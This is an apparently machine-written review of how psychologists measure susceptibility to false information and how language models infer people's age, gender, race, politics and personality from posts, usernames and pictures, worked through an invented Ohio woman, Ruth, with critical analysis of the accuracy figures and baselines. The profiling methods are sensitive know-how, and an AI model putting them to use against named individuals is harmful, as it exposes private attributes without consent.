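# Estimating individual susceptibility to false information with personas and profiles generated by language models

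## What susceptibility to false information means and how it is measured

A person's susceptibility to false information is how likely they are to believe or share false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Psychologists usually measure it by showing people true and false headlines and recording their answers. In recent years researchers have also tried to predict those answers without asking the person, using large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of text. These models take someone's posts, biography or survey answers and estimate how that person would respond to a given claim.

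Ruth, an invented example, is 61, lives in a small town in Ohio, drove a school bus until last year, votes Republican and often complains online about drug companies. A language model is given this description and the false headline "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins", and is asked whether Ruth would accept it. It returns a probability of 0.7. Part of that estimate may reflect Ruth herself, such as her complaints about drug companies. Part may reflect the headline, because some false claims persuade far more people than others. The rest may come from what the model associates with Republicans, Ohio or people in their sixties, or from a tendency to return high figures for anyone. An auditor or ethics board judging the estimate needs to know how much of it concerns Ruth, but cannot tell this from the number alone, and it is also not obvious which outcome the 0.7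 refers to.

### Believing, sharing and telling true from false

Accepting a claim can mean believing it or sharing it. Piksa, Noworyta and colleagues (2022) asked about both in *Cognitive Processes and Personality Traits Underlying Four Phenotypes of Susceptibility to (Mis)Information*. They showed 184 American participants 24 headlines about COVID-19 in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true. Participants rated on six-point scales whether each headline was true, whether they would "like" it and whether they would share it. The ratings for liking and sharing were so closely correlated (0.88 for the false headlines, where the maximum is 1) that the researchers merged them into one engagement score and kept belief separate.

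People share things for purposes that have little to do with accuracy. *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility study suggests*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes an experiment in which half the participants judged the accuracy of headlines before deciding whether to share them. These participants were less likely to share false headlines than those who skipped that step. If people shared only what they had already judged true, the extra question should have changed little. The difference between belief and sharing is even clearer when comparing age groups. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments with 11,561 participants and found that older adults judged headlines better than younger ones, although earlier research had found that older adults share the most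 false news. An estimate that Ruth believes the vaccine headline therefore does not establish that she will share it, and a model shown to predict belief may not predict sharing.

Discernment is a different quantity again: a person's average accuracy rating for true headlines minus the average for false ones. Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025), in *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, give the formula, which in words is

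discernment = (sum of ratings for true headlines ÷ number of true headlines) − (sum of ratings for false headlines ÷ number of false headlines)

Ratings in the data run from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Suppose Ruth rates four true headlines 4, 3, 3 and 2, and four false ones 3, 2, 2 and 1, with the 3 going to the vaccine headline. Her averages are 3.0 and 2.0, so her discernment, the difference between them, is 1.0 on a scale from −3 to 3. She leans towards believing the vaccine claim but tells true from false fairly well overall, so a correct prediction about one headline is weak evidence of how susceptible she is in general.

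Her neighbour Dan trusts almost nothing he reads. He rates the true headlines 1, 2, 1 and 1, and every false one 1. His average belief in false headlines is 1.0, the lowest possible score, so by that measure alone he looks better protected than Ruth. His average for true headlines is 1.25, which makes his discernment only 1.25 − 1.0 = 0.25. He rejects the vaccine scare, but he would also reject a genuine warning about a measles outbreak at the local school. Researchers cannot tell Dan from a well-informed reader if they show people only false headlines, as happened in several of the studies that Pratelli and Petrocchi reviewed.

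Readers like Dan are not rare. Piksa and colleagues split their 184 participants at the sample's midpoint, once for ratings of true headlines and once for ratings of false ones. The two largest groups were the "Doubters", who were low on both, and the "Consumers", who were high on both. Fewer people rated true headlines high and false ones low, or the reverse. Because the midpoint depends on the sample, the labels describe how a person compared with the other participants, not a fixed type.

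### Truth sensitivity and acceptance threshold

The discernment score is also flawed because it depends on how people use the rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled readers who answer on a seven-point scale and all have the same ability to tell true from false. Readers who used the whole scale scored 0.997. Cautious readers, who wanted more evidence before giving a high rating, scored 1.184. Readers who mostly chose 1 or 7 scored 2.180, more than double the first figure.

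The remedy is signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, explain how it applies to news. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false headlines that the person calls true. From these come two separate scores:

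truth sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

acceptance threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. A high d′ means the person separates true from false headlines well. A high c means the person is reluctant to call headlines true, and a negative c means the person readily accepts them. Proportions of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so researchers replace 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines of that kind.

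Let Ruth and Dan now judge 20 true and 20 false headlines, and add Carl, who believes nearly everything.

| Person | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Truth sensitivity (d′) | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| Dan | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Carl | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.36 | −1.46 |

Dan falls for one false headline and Ruth for five, yet his truth sensitivity is about a quarter of hers. Carl falls for eighteen but has the same truth sensitivity as Dan, and the two men differ only in their threshold. For answers on a rating scale, Higham and colleagues recommend a related measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Across their three kinds of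 reader, this area varied by 0.019, while the difference score varied by 1.183.

Thresholds also vary within one person, since most people accept a claim more readily when it suits them. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measure this "myside bias" as the difference between c for congenial claims and c for uncongenial ones. In their first study, 274 Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines. In their second, 222 people with favourable or unfavourable views of COVID-19 vaccines judged 80 statements about those vaccines. Truth sensitivity, threshold and myside bias each helped to predict who accepted false claims, but their relative importance depended on the subject. The general threshold was the strongest of the three predictors for congenial political falsehoods and the weakest for congenial falsehoods about vaccines. How Ruth handles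 political news is therefore an uncertain guide to how she handles news about vaccines. Agreement can also have a large effect on belief while barely changing the ability to tell true claims from false ones. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a study of politicians' statements, political agreement raised overall belief with an effect size of about 0.66 and discernment with one of about 0.08.

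### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

For years each research team chose its own headlines, scale and mix of true and false, which made results hard to compare. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard test that measures belief but not sharing. The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to generate thousands of false headlines in the style of existing conspiracy and deception scales. They took real headlines from outlets with a record of accuracy and little partisan slant, such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Expert reviewers cut a pool of 413 headlines to 100, which 409 Americans then sorted into real and fake. The researchers kept ten real and ten false headlines that separated strong judges from weak ones and covered a range of difficulty and topics. The vaccine headline in Ruth's case is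 one of the ten false ones.

The score is the number of correct answers out of 20. It averaged 15.7 in that first sample, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3.35. Additional scores for distrust and naivety distinguish people like Dan from people like Carl.

Some false headlines are much easier to spot than others. Participants found it easiest to spot as false the claim that officials had illegally manipulated the weather to cause storms, and hardest to spot the claim that officials had manipulated stock prices to hide scandals. A model could therefore predict quite well which headlines people fall for without knowing anything about the people. To measure what a profile adds, researchers need to compare the estimate made with it to a no-person baseline, the model's prediction when it has no information about the individual.

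People's scores also change over time, which limits how accurately they can be predicted. Of the original participants, 225 took the test again eight to nine months later, and their two scores correlated at 0.58. If that figure reflects the lasting part of the score and the rest is noise, even perfect knowledge of the lasting part would correlate with the score from a single sitting at only about 0.76, the square root of 0.58. Different headline tests are also not interchangeable, as the 20-item score explained only 33% of the variance (R², the share of the differences between people that it accounts for) in a separate fact-checking task about COVID-19.

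The largest study to use the test is *Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (2025) by Yara Kyrychenko, Hyunjin Koo and colleagues, summarised in PANGEA Lab's *"Hot Paper" Spotlight* (2025). Dolan's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers put the test on a public website and analysed the results of 66,242 people from 24 countries who took it between June 2023 and July 2024. The group averages below come from *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*, an article by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

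| Characteristic | Lowest average (out of 20) | Highest average (out of 20) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Generation Z, 16.42 | Generation X, 17.86 | 1.44 |
| Education | High school or less, 16.35 | Graduate or professional degree, 17.92 | 1.57 |
| Politics | Extremely conservative, 15.36 | Extremely liberal, 17.88 | 2.52 |
| Gender | Non-binary or third gender, 17.18 | Male, 17.69 | 0.51 |

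The gaps between groups are small, though with so many participants they are statistically reliable. The gap between Generation Z and Generation X is less than half the spread between individuals in the test's first sample. A group prior is an expectation about a person based on the typical answers of a demographic group. It would move the forecast for a given member by one or two headlines out of 20, and individuals within the group probably differ by more than that.

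The sample is also a reason for caution, because participants chose to take the test and took it in English. Most groups scored above the average of the first, paid sample, which suggests that people who seek out such a test tend to be good at it. About 79% placed themselves on the liberal side, and only 245 called themselves extremely conservative. Two of the test's ten false headlines disparage the left and none disparages the right, so myside bias could slightly lower conservatives' scores. However, Maertens and colleagues checked their items in the first sample and found none that worked differently by ideology.

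### Who is susceptible, and where findings conflict

Analytic thinking is the best-supported predictor of belief. Researchers usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. In the pooled data of Sultan and colleagues, analytic thinking had the strongest link with truth sensitivity of all the personal characteristics in their main model, with a coefficient of 0.66. Hubeny and colleagues found the same link for both politics and vaccines. They also found that truth sensitivity was higher in people who scored higher on open-minded thinking, and lower in people who were more inclined to suspect conspiracies or to find depth in meaningless sentences.

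These links are real but modest. The strongest correlation between any of their 15 trait measures and acceptance of false claims was 0.39, which explains about 15% of the variance. None of the 15 was reliably related to the acceptance threshold or to myside bias. A list of Ruth's traits would therefore help somewhat in predicting how well she separates true claims from false ones, but very little in predicting how convincing a claim must be before she accepts it or how far she favours her own side.

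In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues found instead that myside bias and partisanship explained susceptibility better than analytic thinking did among 2,622 Americans. The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Analytic thinking mainly affects truth sensitivity, while partisanship mainly affects the threshold, so either can better predict a score that mixes the two, depending on how partisan the headlines are.

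Republicans showed lower truth sensitivity than Democrats in the pooled data (a coefficient of −0.42), and conservatives scored lower in the large web study. Supporters of both parties were more inclined to call a headline true when it suited their side, with no credible difference between the parties. Sultan and colleagues point to research in which false news tends to favour conservative positions and true news liberal ones, so part of the party gap in truth sensitivity may come from which headlines are available. The party gap was smaller than the gap between two online panels, where participants recruited through MTurk outperformed those recruited through Lucid by 0.60.

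The pooled experiments and the web study both found that older people judge headlines better, though older adults who join online studies probably have more digital skill than others their age. Their results for education differ. Scores in the web study rose with every level of schooling, and van Duijvenvoorde, Blankenstein and Ma also found better discernment among the more educated in a sample of 1,980 adults aged 18 to 34. Sultan and colleagues found no credible effect of education on truth sensitivity, only a slight tendency among the more educated to call headlines true. Their model held analytic thinking constant, which may have hidden an effect of education. Findings on personality are even less consistent. In the studies that Pratelli and Petrocchi review, openness was associated with better discernment in an American sample and with more belief in false headlines in a Singaporean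 one, while a British study found no significant associations.

The effect of trust in science and the media depends on which sources a person trusts, and general distrust does not protect against false information, as Dan's case shows. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, people generally find false information more believable when it comes from their own group, and partisans rate congenial sources as more credible. Social contacts probably also influence belief partly by repeating claims. In the six experiments that recorded familiarity, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more inclined to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, whether or not it was true. But the evidence on social needs is mixed. A strong need to belong predicted better discernment among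 young adults in research by van Duijvenvoorde and colleagues, but slightly worse truth sensitivity in one of the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues.

### Three routes to an estimate

A language model can estimate Ruth's susceptibility by inferring her attributes from her posts, scoring her behaviour directly, or answering in her place.

Inferring attributes produces a profile, which describes a real person by attributes that the person reported or a model inferred. Ruth's posts might suggest her age, her party and her distrust of drug companies, and a model can then estimate her susceptibility from what researchers know about people with those attributes. The model may get Ruth's age or party wrong, and even a correct profile would predict her susceptibility only roughly, because the associations described above are modest. Some of the best predictors, such as a score on the Cognitive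 Reflection Test, rarely appear in posts.

Susceptibility can be scored directly from a person's online behaviour, without first describing the person. The crudest method calculates the proportion of a user's posts that are false. *Decoding Susceptibility* (2023) rejects this as unrealistically simple and proposes a computational model that estimates susceptibility at scale. The proportion measures how much of what a user shares is false, which may not reflect what the user believes.

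In the remaining approach, the language model itself answers the question as a persona, a character that it adopts on instruction and that is built from a profile or from group traits. Pratelli and Petrocchi created a persona for each of 336 participants in an earlier study by giving the model that person's 30 answers to a personality questionnaire. They then had every persona rate the 24 headlines that the participants had rated. If such ratings are used to calculate a discernment score, the problem that Higham and colleagues describe applies here too, because a model that favours the middle of the scale will score differently from people for that reason alone.

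A digital twin is a persona built from extensive data on one real person and meant to answer as that person would. A persona built only from the description "a Republican woman of 61 from Ohio" can add little to a group prior, because the description fits many people besides Ruth. A twin built from hundreds of Ruth's own earlier answers has information that could distinguish her from the group.

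## Inferring personal attributes from posts and accounts

A profile of Ruth can start from just a display name, a two-line biography and a few dozen posts. The person building the profile puts these into a prompt, lists the attributes of interest with the permitted answers, and asks the model to choose. Older methods needed data from thousands of users whose age or politics the researchers already knew, so that a program could learn which words went with which answers. A large language model doesn't need such examples because it has already learned many of those associations from its general training text.

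The wording of the prompt determines how a model answers when it has too little evidence. *Polarization by Default* (2026), a study of bias in content recommendation, prompts a model to infer gender, political leaning and minority status from only explicit or strongly implied evidence, and allows the answer "unknown". Several of the prompts described below omit that option. The model must then name a party even for a user who has posted only about her garden, and the answer looks the same as one based on a photograph of her campaign sign.

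### Cues in text, names and pictures

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive test of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. It used 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and asked nine models to infer eight attributes. The first guess from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was right in 85.5% of cases, and one of its top three guesses was right in 95.2%. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%), lowest for income (62.5%), and 78.3% for age. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, had an overall accuracy of 51%.

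Some cues reveal an attribute almost directly, such as "retired engineer" in a biography, while others require general knowledge to interpret. In one example from Staab and colleagues, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. Such indirect cues are hard to remove. After a commercial tool blanked out places, ages, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still identified the location in about 55% of cases, down from 86%.

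The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, who carefully read each profile and wrote down what they could tell about its owner, and who may also have been wrong. They scored only the attributes of which they were at least fairly certain. That came to 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight attributes), or about two per person, so the score does not mean that GPT-4 could fill in most of a stranger's profile. For most of the remaining answers, the comments presumably revealed too little. Politics and personality were not among the eight attributes.

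Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, and measured what each kind of cue adds. They collected 263 American profiles from X (formerly Twitter) and gave the model the name alone, then added in turn the biography, one post, two more posts and the profile picture. An older model, GPT-4o, handled the picture step. The first row of the table, calculated from the paper's counts of people in each group, is the score of a program that ignores the profile and always gives the most common answer.

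| Information given | Age (six bands) | Gender | Race or ethnicity (five groups) | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, commonest answer every time | 24% | 56% | 34% | 6% |
| Name | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Name and biography | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| The same and one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| The same and three posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| The same and a picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

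A name is almost enough to infer gender but helps little with age. Biographies and a first post help with age, and two more posts add almost nothing. Even with all the available information, the model got gender, age and race all right for only half of the people. The researchers also made the task easier by replacing anyone whose cues were ambiguous. They judged race mainly from selfies, so adding pictures gave the model much of the same evidence they had used to decide the correct answer.

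Inferring age from writing style works only when the writer's style is typical for their age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on texts that break the usual link between formal writing and older authors. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. If Ruth picked up her slang from the teenagers on her school bus, a model could wrongly estimate her age as 30 with high confidence.

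### Politics from posts about other things

Knowing Ruth's party would improve the estimate of her susceptibility more than knowing her gender would, but party is harder to infer. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B the arguments of 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They added 1,992 Reddit users whom they had labelled by their activity in two partisan forums. Both samples were split almost evenly between the parties, so always guessing the same party would be right about half the time.

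The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. Each party's F1 score combines the share of the model's labels for that party that are correct and the share of the party's members the model identifies. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.5, and perfect answers give 1. From a single text, GPT-4o reached 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, not far above guessing.

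Combining texts from the same user improved the results considerably. The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took a majority vote over each user's highest-confidence texts. On topics other than politics, GPT-4o then reached 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Texts with the lowest confidence rating scored around 0.5, and those with the highest scored above 0.8.

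The model could identify a writer's party more easily from texts about religion, science or health than from texts about sports, music or fashion. Within each topic, it was most confident about texts that contained politically charged words such as "abortion" and "climate", but also about those that mentioned "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". Some of the words that helped it most, such as "minimum wage", were equally common in both parties, so it must have used the surrounding context as well as the words themselves.

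These results come from people who had made their politics unusually visible, by declaring a party on a debating site or by winning approval in a partisan forum. The model also had to choose between two parties, and the test included no one without a leaning. Accuracy would probably be lower for a typical American who votes irregularly and posts mostly about family.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) inferred personal attributes from the advertisements people saw during short browsing sessions, rather than from anything they wrote. Its model identified the preferred party correctly in 35% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. But if more than 35% of these people preferred the same party, always guessing that party would have been more accurate than the model.

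### Inference from a username alone

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only a username on X. The models could browse the web to look up the account, then choose an age band, gender, social class and political orientation. The researchers concluded in July 2025 that the models predict demographics "with reasonable accuracy". Anyone who knows a username could request a profile this way, lawfully or not.

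The first test used 48 fictional people, one for each combination of four age bands, two genders, two political orientations and three class levels. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each person and produced biographies and pictures, and research assistants ran the accounts for 15 days. X suspended 21 accounts, which left 27. GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, identified gender correctly in 93% of cases. GPT-4o identified political orientation correctly in 48% of cases, and o3 and the open model Llama-3-8B-Web did so in 52%, about the same as random guessing. With so few accounts, chance alone could move such a figure by almost 20 percentage points either way. Still, GPT-4o had written the posts to reflect a given political orientation, which should have made the task easier than it would be with real people.

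A model can return a complete profile without reading anything the person wrote. Only the name and picture remained visible on the suspended accounts, yet the models were about as accurate on gender and politics for these as for working accounts. They probably relied on names and pictures for the working accounts too. Mistral, another model the researchers tried, also supplied demographic answers, but when they asked it to explain one, its output stated that it could not access individual Twitter accounts.

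The second test used real Twitter users from a 2018 survey reported in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter* (Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021). The survey covered 1,901 users, mostly from Britain and the United States, and 1,384 of their accounts still existed under the same username. The table compares the accuracy of the two OpenAI models with two benchmarks.

| Attribute | Random guess | GPT-4o | o3 | Commonest answer every time |
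|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four bands) | 25% | 72% | 90% | Not reported |
| Gender | 50% | 78% | 79% | About 55% |
| Social class (three levels) | 33% | 88% | 65% | Not reported |
| Politics (three positions) | 33% | 59% | 42% | Not reported |

Every figure except o3's on politics exceeds 50%, which Alizadeh and colleagues call substantially above random chance. But their categories are very uneven. The survey offered five social classes, and the researchers merged lower middle, middle and upper middle into one. They also counted people who called themselves somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative as "moderate". One of the four age bands runs from 25 to 64.

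If 900 of 1,000 participants belonged to the merged middle class, a program that always answered "middle" without opening any accounts would score 90%, beating GPT-4o's 88%. The paper does not report the actual shares, so the figures in the table can serve only as thresholds. GPT-4o outperformed this program on class only if fewer than 88% of participants were in the merged middle. The true share could well be higher, because that category excludes only those who called themselves lower or upper class.

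The threshold for politics is 59%, and the merged category could well hold a larger share, since it excludes only people with strong views on either side. For age, the wide band includes everyone from 25 to 32 and most of the half of the original sample who were 33 or older, so it could easily hold more than GPT-4o's 72%. o3's 90% is harder to explain this way, because more than a tenth of a sample with a median age of 33 probably falls outside the band.

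Gender is the only attribute for which the comparison is possible and clearly favours the models. Women made up 55% of the original sample, and both models' accuracy was more than 20 points above that figure. But a first name often reveals gender, and the large web study found only a small gap in susceptibility between men and women.

A model's accuracy can look high because most people in the sample belong to one category. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), the model Claude guessed the race of authors from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the authors were White, so guessing White every time would have been just as accurate. Claude recognised almost all of the White authors and did little better than chance with the others. A table of how many people the model identified in each category would have shown whether Alizadeh and colleagues'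 results have the same problem.

Their results also depended heavily on the prompt. A different wording lowered o3's accuracy on class from 65% to 18% for the same people. GPT-4o's accuracy on politics fell from 59% to 34% when it received a link to the profile instead of the username. The researchers compared all six versions of the prompt on these participants before choosing one for their main results, so the published figures are somewhat optimistic. The participants had also described themselves about seven years before the models looked them up, so some of their answers may have been out of date.

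### Personality from posts

Posts reveal personality less clearly than gender or party. Most studies use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits made up of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's latest 200 updates in batches of 20, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait, and averaged the ratings.

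The inferred scores correlated with the users' own at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, and correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.22 to 0.33. The overall average of 0.29 means that the inferred scores account for about 8% of the differences between people, which is weak for judging one person. Models that other researchers had trained specifically for the task averaged 0.37. In a subgroup of 68 users, Facebook friends' ratings on a ten-item questionnaire correlated with the users' own answers at about 0.30, roughly the same as the language models' scores.

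A correlation shows how well a model ranks people, but not whether its scores are too high or too low. Both models rated users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves, and on several traits the models' errors were larger for men. A neuroticism score of 4 out of 5 in Ruth's profile may therefore be too high, even if the model ranks her correctly among other users.

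Later work has found similar correlations. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4 inferred the Big Five personality traits from written text with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. The model's confidence did not match its accuracy, unlike in Lee and colleagues' work on political party. An auditor should therefore not assume that a confidence score useful for one attribute will be useful for another.

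*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better models do with a person's posts than without them, which these correlations don't measure. The study used GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Given the posts of 125 Facebook users with at least 25 posts each, the models filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. They then filled it in without any posts, as a baseline. For a further comparison, the researchers drew trait scores at random from the distribution in a survey of more than 130,000 people.

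The posts did not consistently help. When the models answered one item at a time, GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50 points on the five-point scale with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma's was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. All four errors are lower than the 0.68 from random draws, but that is an easy standard to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the population average for everyone produces about 30% less error than drawing at random.

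Posts helped most where a model had done very badly without them. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, adding posts reduced its error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, but random draws had an error of 0.75 on the same trait. Llama could have made most of that improvement by moving its answers towards the human average, with little knowledge of the individual.

The models made their largest errors on people with unusual personalities. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.4 for the middle half of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter, but 1.1 for the least open quarter, because it tended to describe people as open whether or not they were. In general, the models gave people at the extremes answers that were too close to average. Someone who is exceptionally easy or hard to deceive may well be unusual in other ways too, so an ethics board would want to know whether the estimate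 is accurate for such a person.

When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models more of a user's writing, the error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed level. Peters and Matz, by contrast, had found that accuracy improved with more posts, although the first 20 already provided much of it. Models also had difficulty answering questionnaires in line with a known personality. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave them a user's true trait scores instead of the posts, only GPT-4 produced convincingly faithful answers, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism.

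The two studies do not necessarily disagree about whether posts contain usable information, because a correlation of 0.3 barely reduces the error for an individual. With a correlation of r, even a perfectly calibrated prediction leaves √(1 − r²) of the original spread. For r = 0.3 that is √0.91, or about 0.95, so the typical error shrinks by only about 5%. An improvement that small can be detected when averaged over 1,000 people but is hard to detect among 125.

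A better objection to the negative result is the age of the models. Di Cursi and colleagues published in November 2026 but used four models from 2023 and 2024, and they acknowledge that newer proprietary models may do better. The GPT-5 evidence described above concerns age, gender and race, which leave clearer cues than personality does. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (August 2026) offers limited encouragement. When a model used a single interpretation of 46 users' behaviour, its personality scores correlated negatively with the users' own, which the paper calls "worse than knowing nothing". Having the model weigh several interpretations made the overall correlation positive, but the plausible range, from −0.05 to 0.26, included zero.

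### How errors compound

Inferring a trait is only half of the estimate, because the trait must then predict susceptibility. Suppose a model infers Ruth's openness from her posts, and that inferred openness correlates with true openness at 0.3, about the level that Peters and Matz found. Suppose also that true openness correlates with discernment at 0.2. The correlation between inferred openness and discernment may then be only

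0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

True openness would explain 4% of the variance in discernment (0.2 squared), and inferred openness 0.36%. If the same correlations hold for scores on the 20-headline test, where the standard deviation was 3.35, an inferred openness one standard deviation above average raises Ruth's forecast by 0.06 × 3.35, or 0.2 of a headline. Knowing that her true openness was that far above average would raise it by 0.67.

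A correlation of 0.2 is not too pessimistic. Mosleh and colleagues measured participants' analytic thinking directly, with the Cognitive Reflection Test, and compared it with the trustworthiness of the news sites the participants shared on Twitter. The coefficient was 0.078 after they adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics. That study concerns sharing, and links with belief can be stronger, but a model that has to guess the test score from posts introduces further error.

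Multiplying the two correlations assumes that the model's errors have nothing to do with discernment. Among people with the same true openness, those whom the model rates as more open must be neither better nor worse at judging headlines. Without that assumption, the full formula for linear relationships is

r(inferred, discernment) = a × b + p × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

Here a is the correlation between the inferred and the true trait (0.3), b is the correlation between the true trait and discernment (0.2), and p is the correlation between the inferred trait and discernment among people with the same true trait. If p is zero, the result is 0.06. If p is 0.1, it rises to 0.15, and if p is −0.1, it falls to −0.03. A slight correlation between errors in the inferred trait and discernment can therefore affect the result more than the true trait does. The values of a and b must also hold for the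 people being assessed, and a figure from Facebook users with an average age of 24 may not apply to a 61-year-old woman.

Several weak traits together predict discernment better than one. Five uncorrelated inferred traits, each correlating 0.06 with discernment, would have a combined correlation of about 0.13, which still explains less than 2% of the variation in discernment.

Wrong labels shrink group differences in the same way. Suppose a model identifies the right party for 80% of people, the parties are equally common, and the model errs equally often in both directions. One in five people in each labelled group then belongs to the other party. If the two parties really differed by two headlines out of 20, the labelled groups would differ by only 1.2, provided the model's mistakes were again unrelated to how well people judge headlines.

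Ruth's complaints about drug companies may lead a model to misjudge her openness, but they may also be direct evidence of whether she would believe a false headline about vaccines. A profile that records only "openness: low" discards that evidence.

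## Scoring trust and susceptibility directly from online behaviour

A program can also directly score posts such as Ruth's complaints about drug companies. It learns from many people's data which posts go with which later behaviour, then applies the result to Ruth. In most of this research that behaviour is sharing, because platforms record what people share but not what they believe.

### Classifying people as "fake news spreaders"

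Early studies sorted users into two groups. In 2020, 66 teams entered a contest to identify "fake news spreaders" on Twitter, run by PAN, a yearly competition in text analysis. *Overview of the 8th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2020* (Rangel, Giachanou and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers searched Twitter for stories that fact-checkers had rated false. They counted a user as a spreader if the user had shared at least one of these stories, unless the tweet warned that it was false. For each language, English and Spanish, they kept the 250 users who had shared the most such stories and added 250 in whose timelines they had found none. The teams' programs then read each user's last 100 tweets, excluding any about the false stories.

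Two programs tied for first place with an average accuracy of 77.75%, where guessing would give 50%. Both relied mainly on counts of short sequences of words or characters. People who share false stories therefore seem to write somewhat differently even about other things. But the organisers made the task easier by comparing equal numbers of the heaviest sharers and people who had apparently shared nothing false.

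Outside a competition, spreaders of false stories are far outnumbered by other users. *Less Than You Think*, which linked a survey to respondents' recorded activity on Facebook, found that people rarely shared false articles during the 2016 American election campaign. Suppose 40 of 1,000 users are spreaders and a program classifies 75% of each group correctly. It flags 30 of the spreaders and 240 of the other 960 users, so almost nine in ten of the people it flags are not spreaders. Rangel and colleagues warned of the ethical and legal consequences of such errors. Across all the teams' programs, 35.5% of the English-language users who had shared no false stories were wrongly labelled as spreaders.

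Later classifiers achieved similar or better scores on new data. *Harnessing Personalization Methods to Identify and Predict Unreliable Information Spreader Behavior* (Ashraf, Gruschka and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores of 0.75 on Reddit and 0.82 on Twitter. The best Twitter result used a representation of each user learned by training a program to guess who wrote each post, so it probably reflects personal style and favourite subjects. The study labelled users as spreaders if they had posted at least two links to unreliable sites on Reddit or three on Twitter. Its list of unreliable sites included satire, so someone who shared three satirical articles could count as a spreader without believing them.

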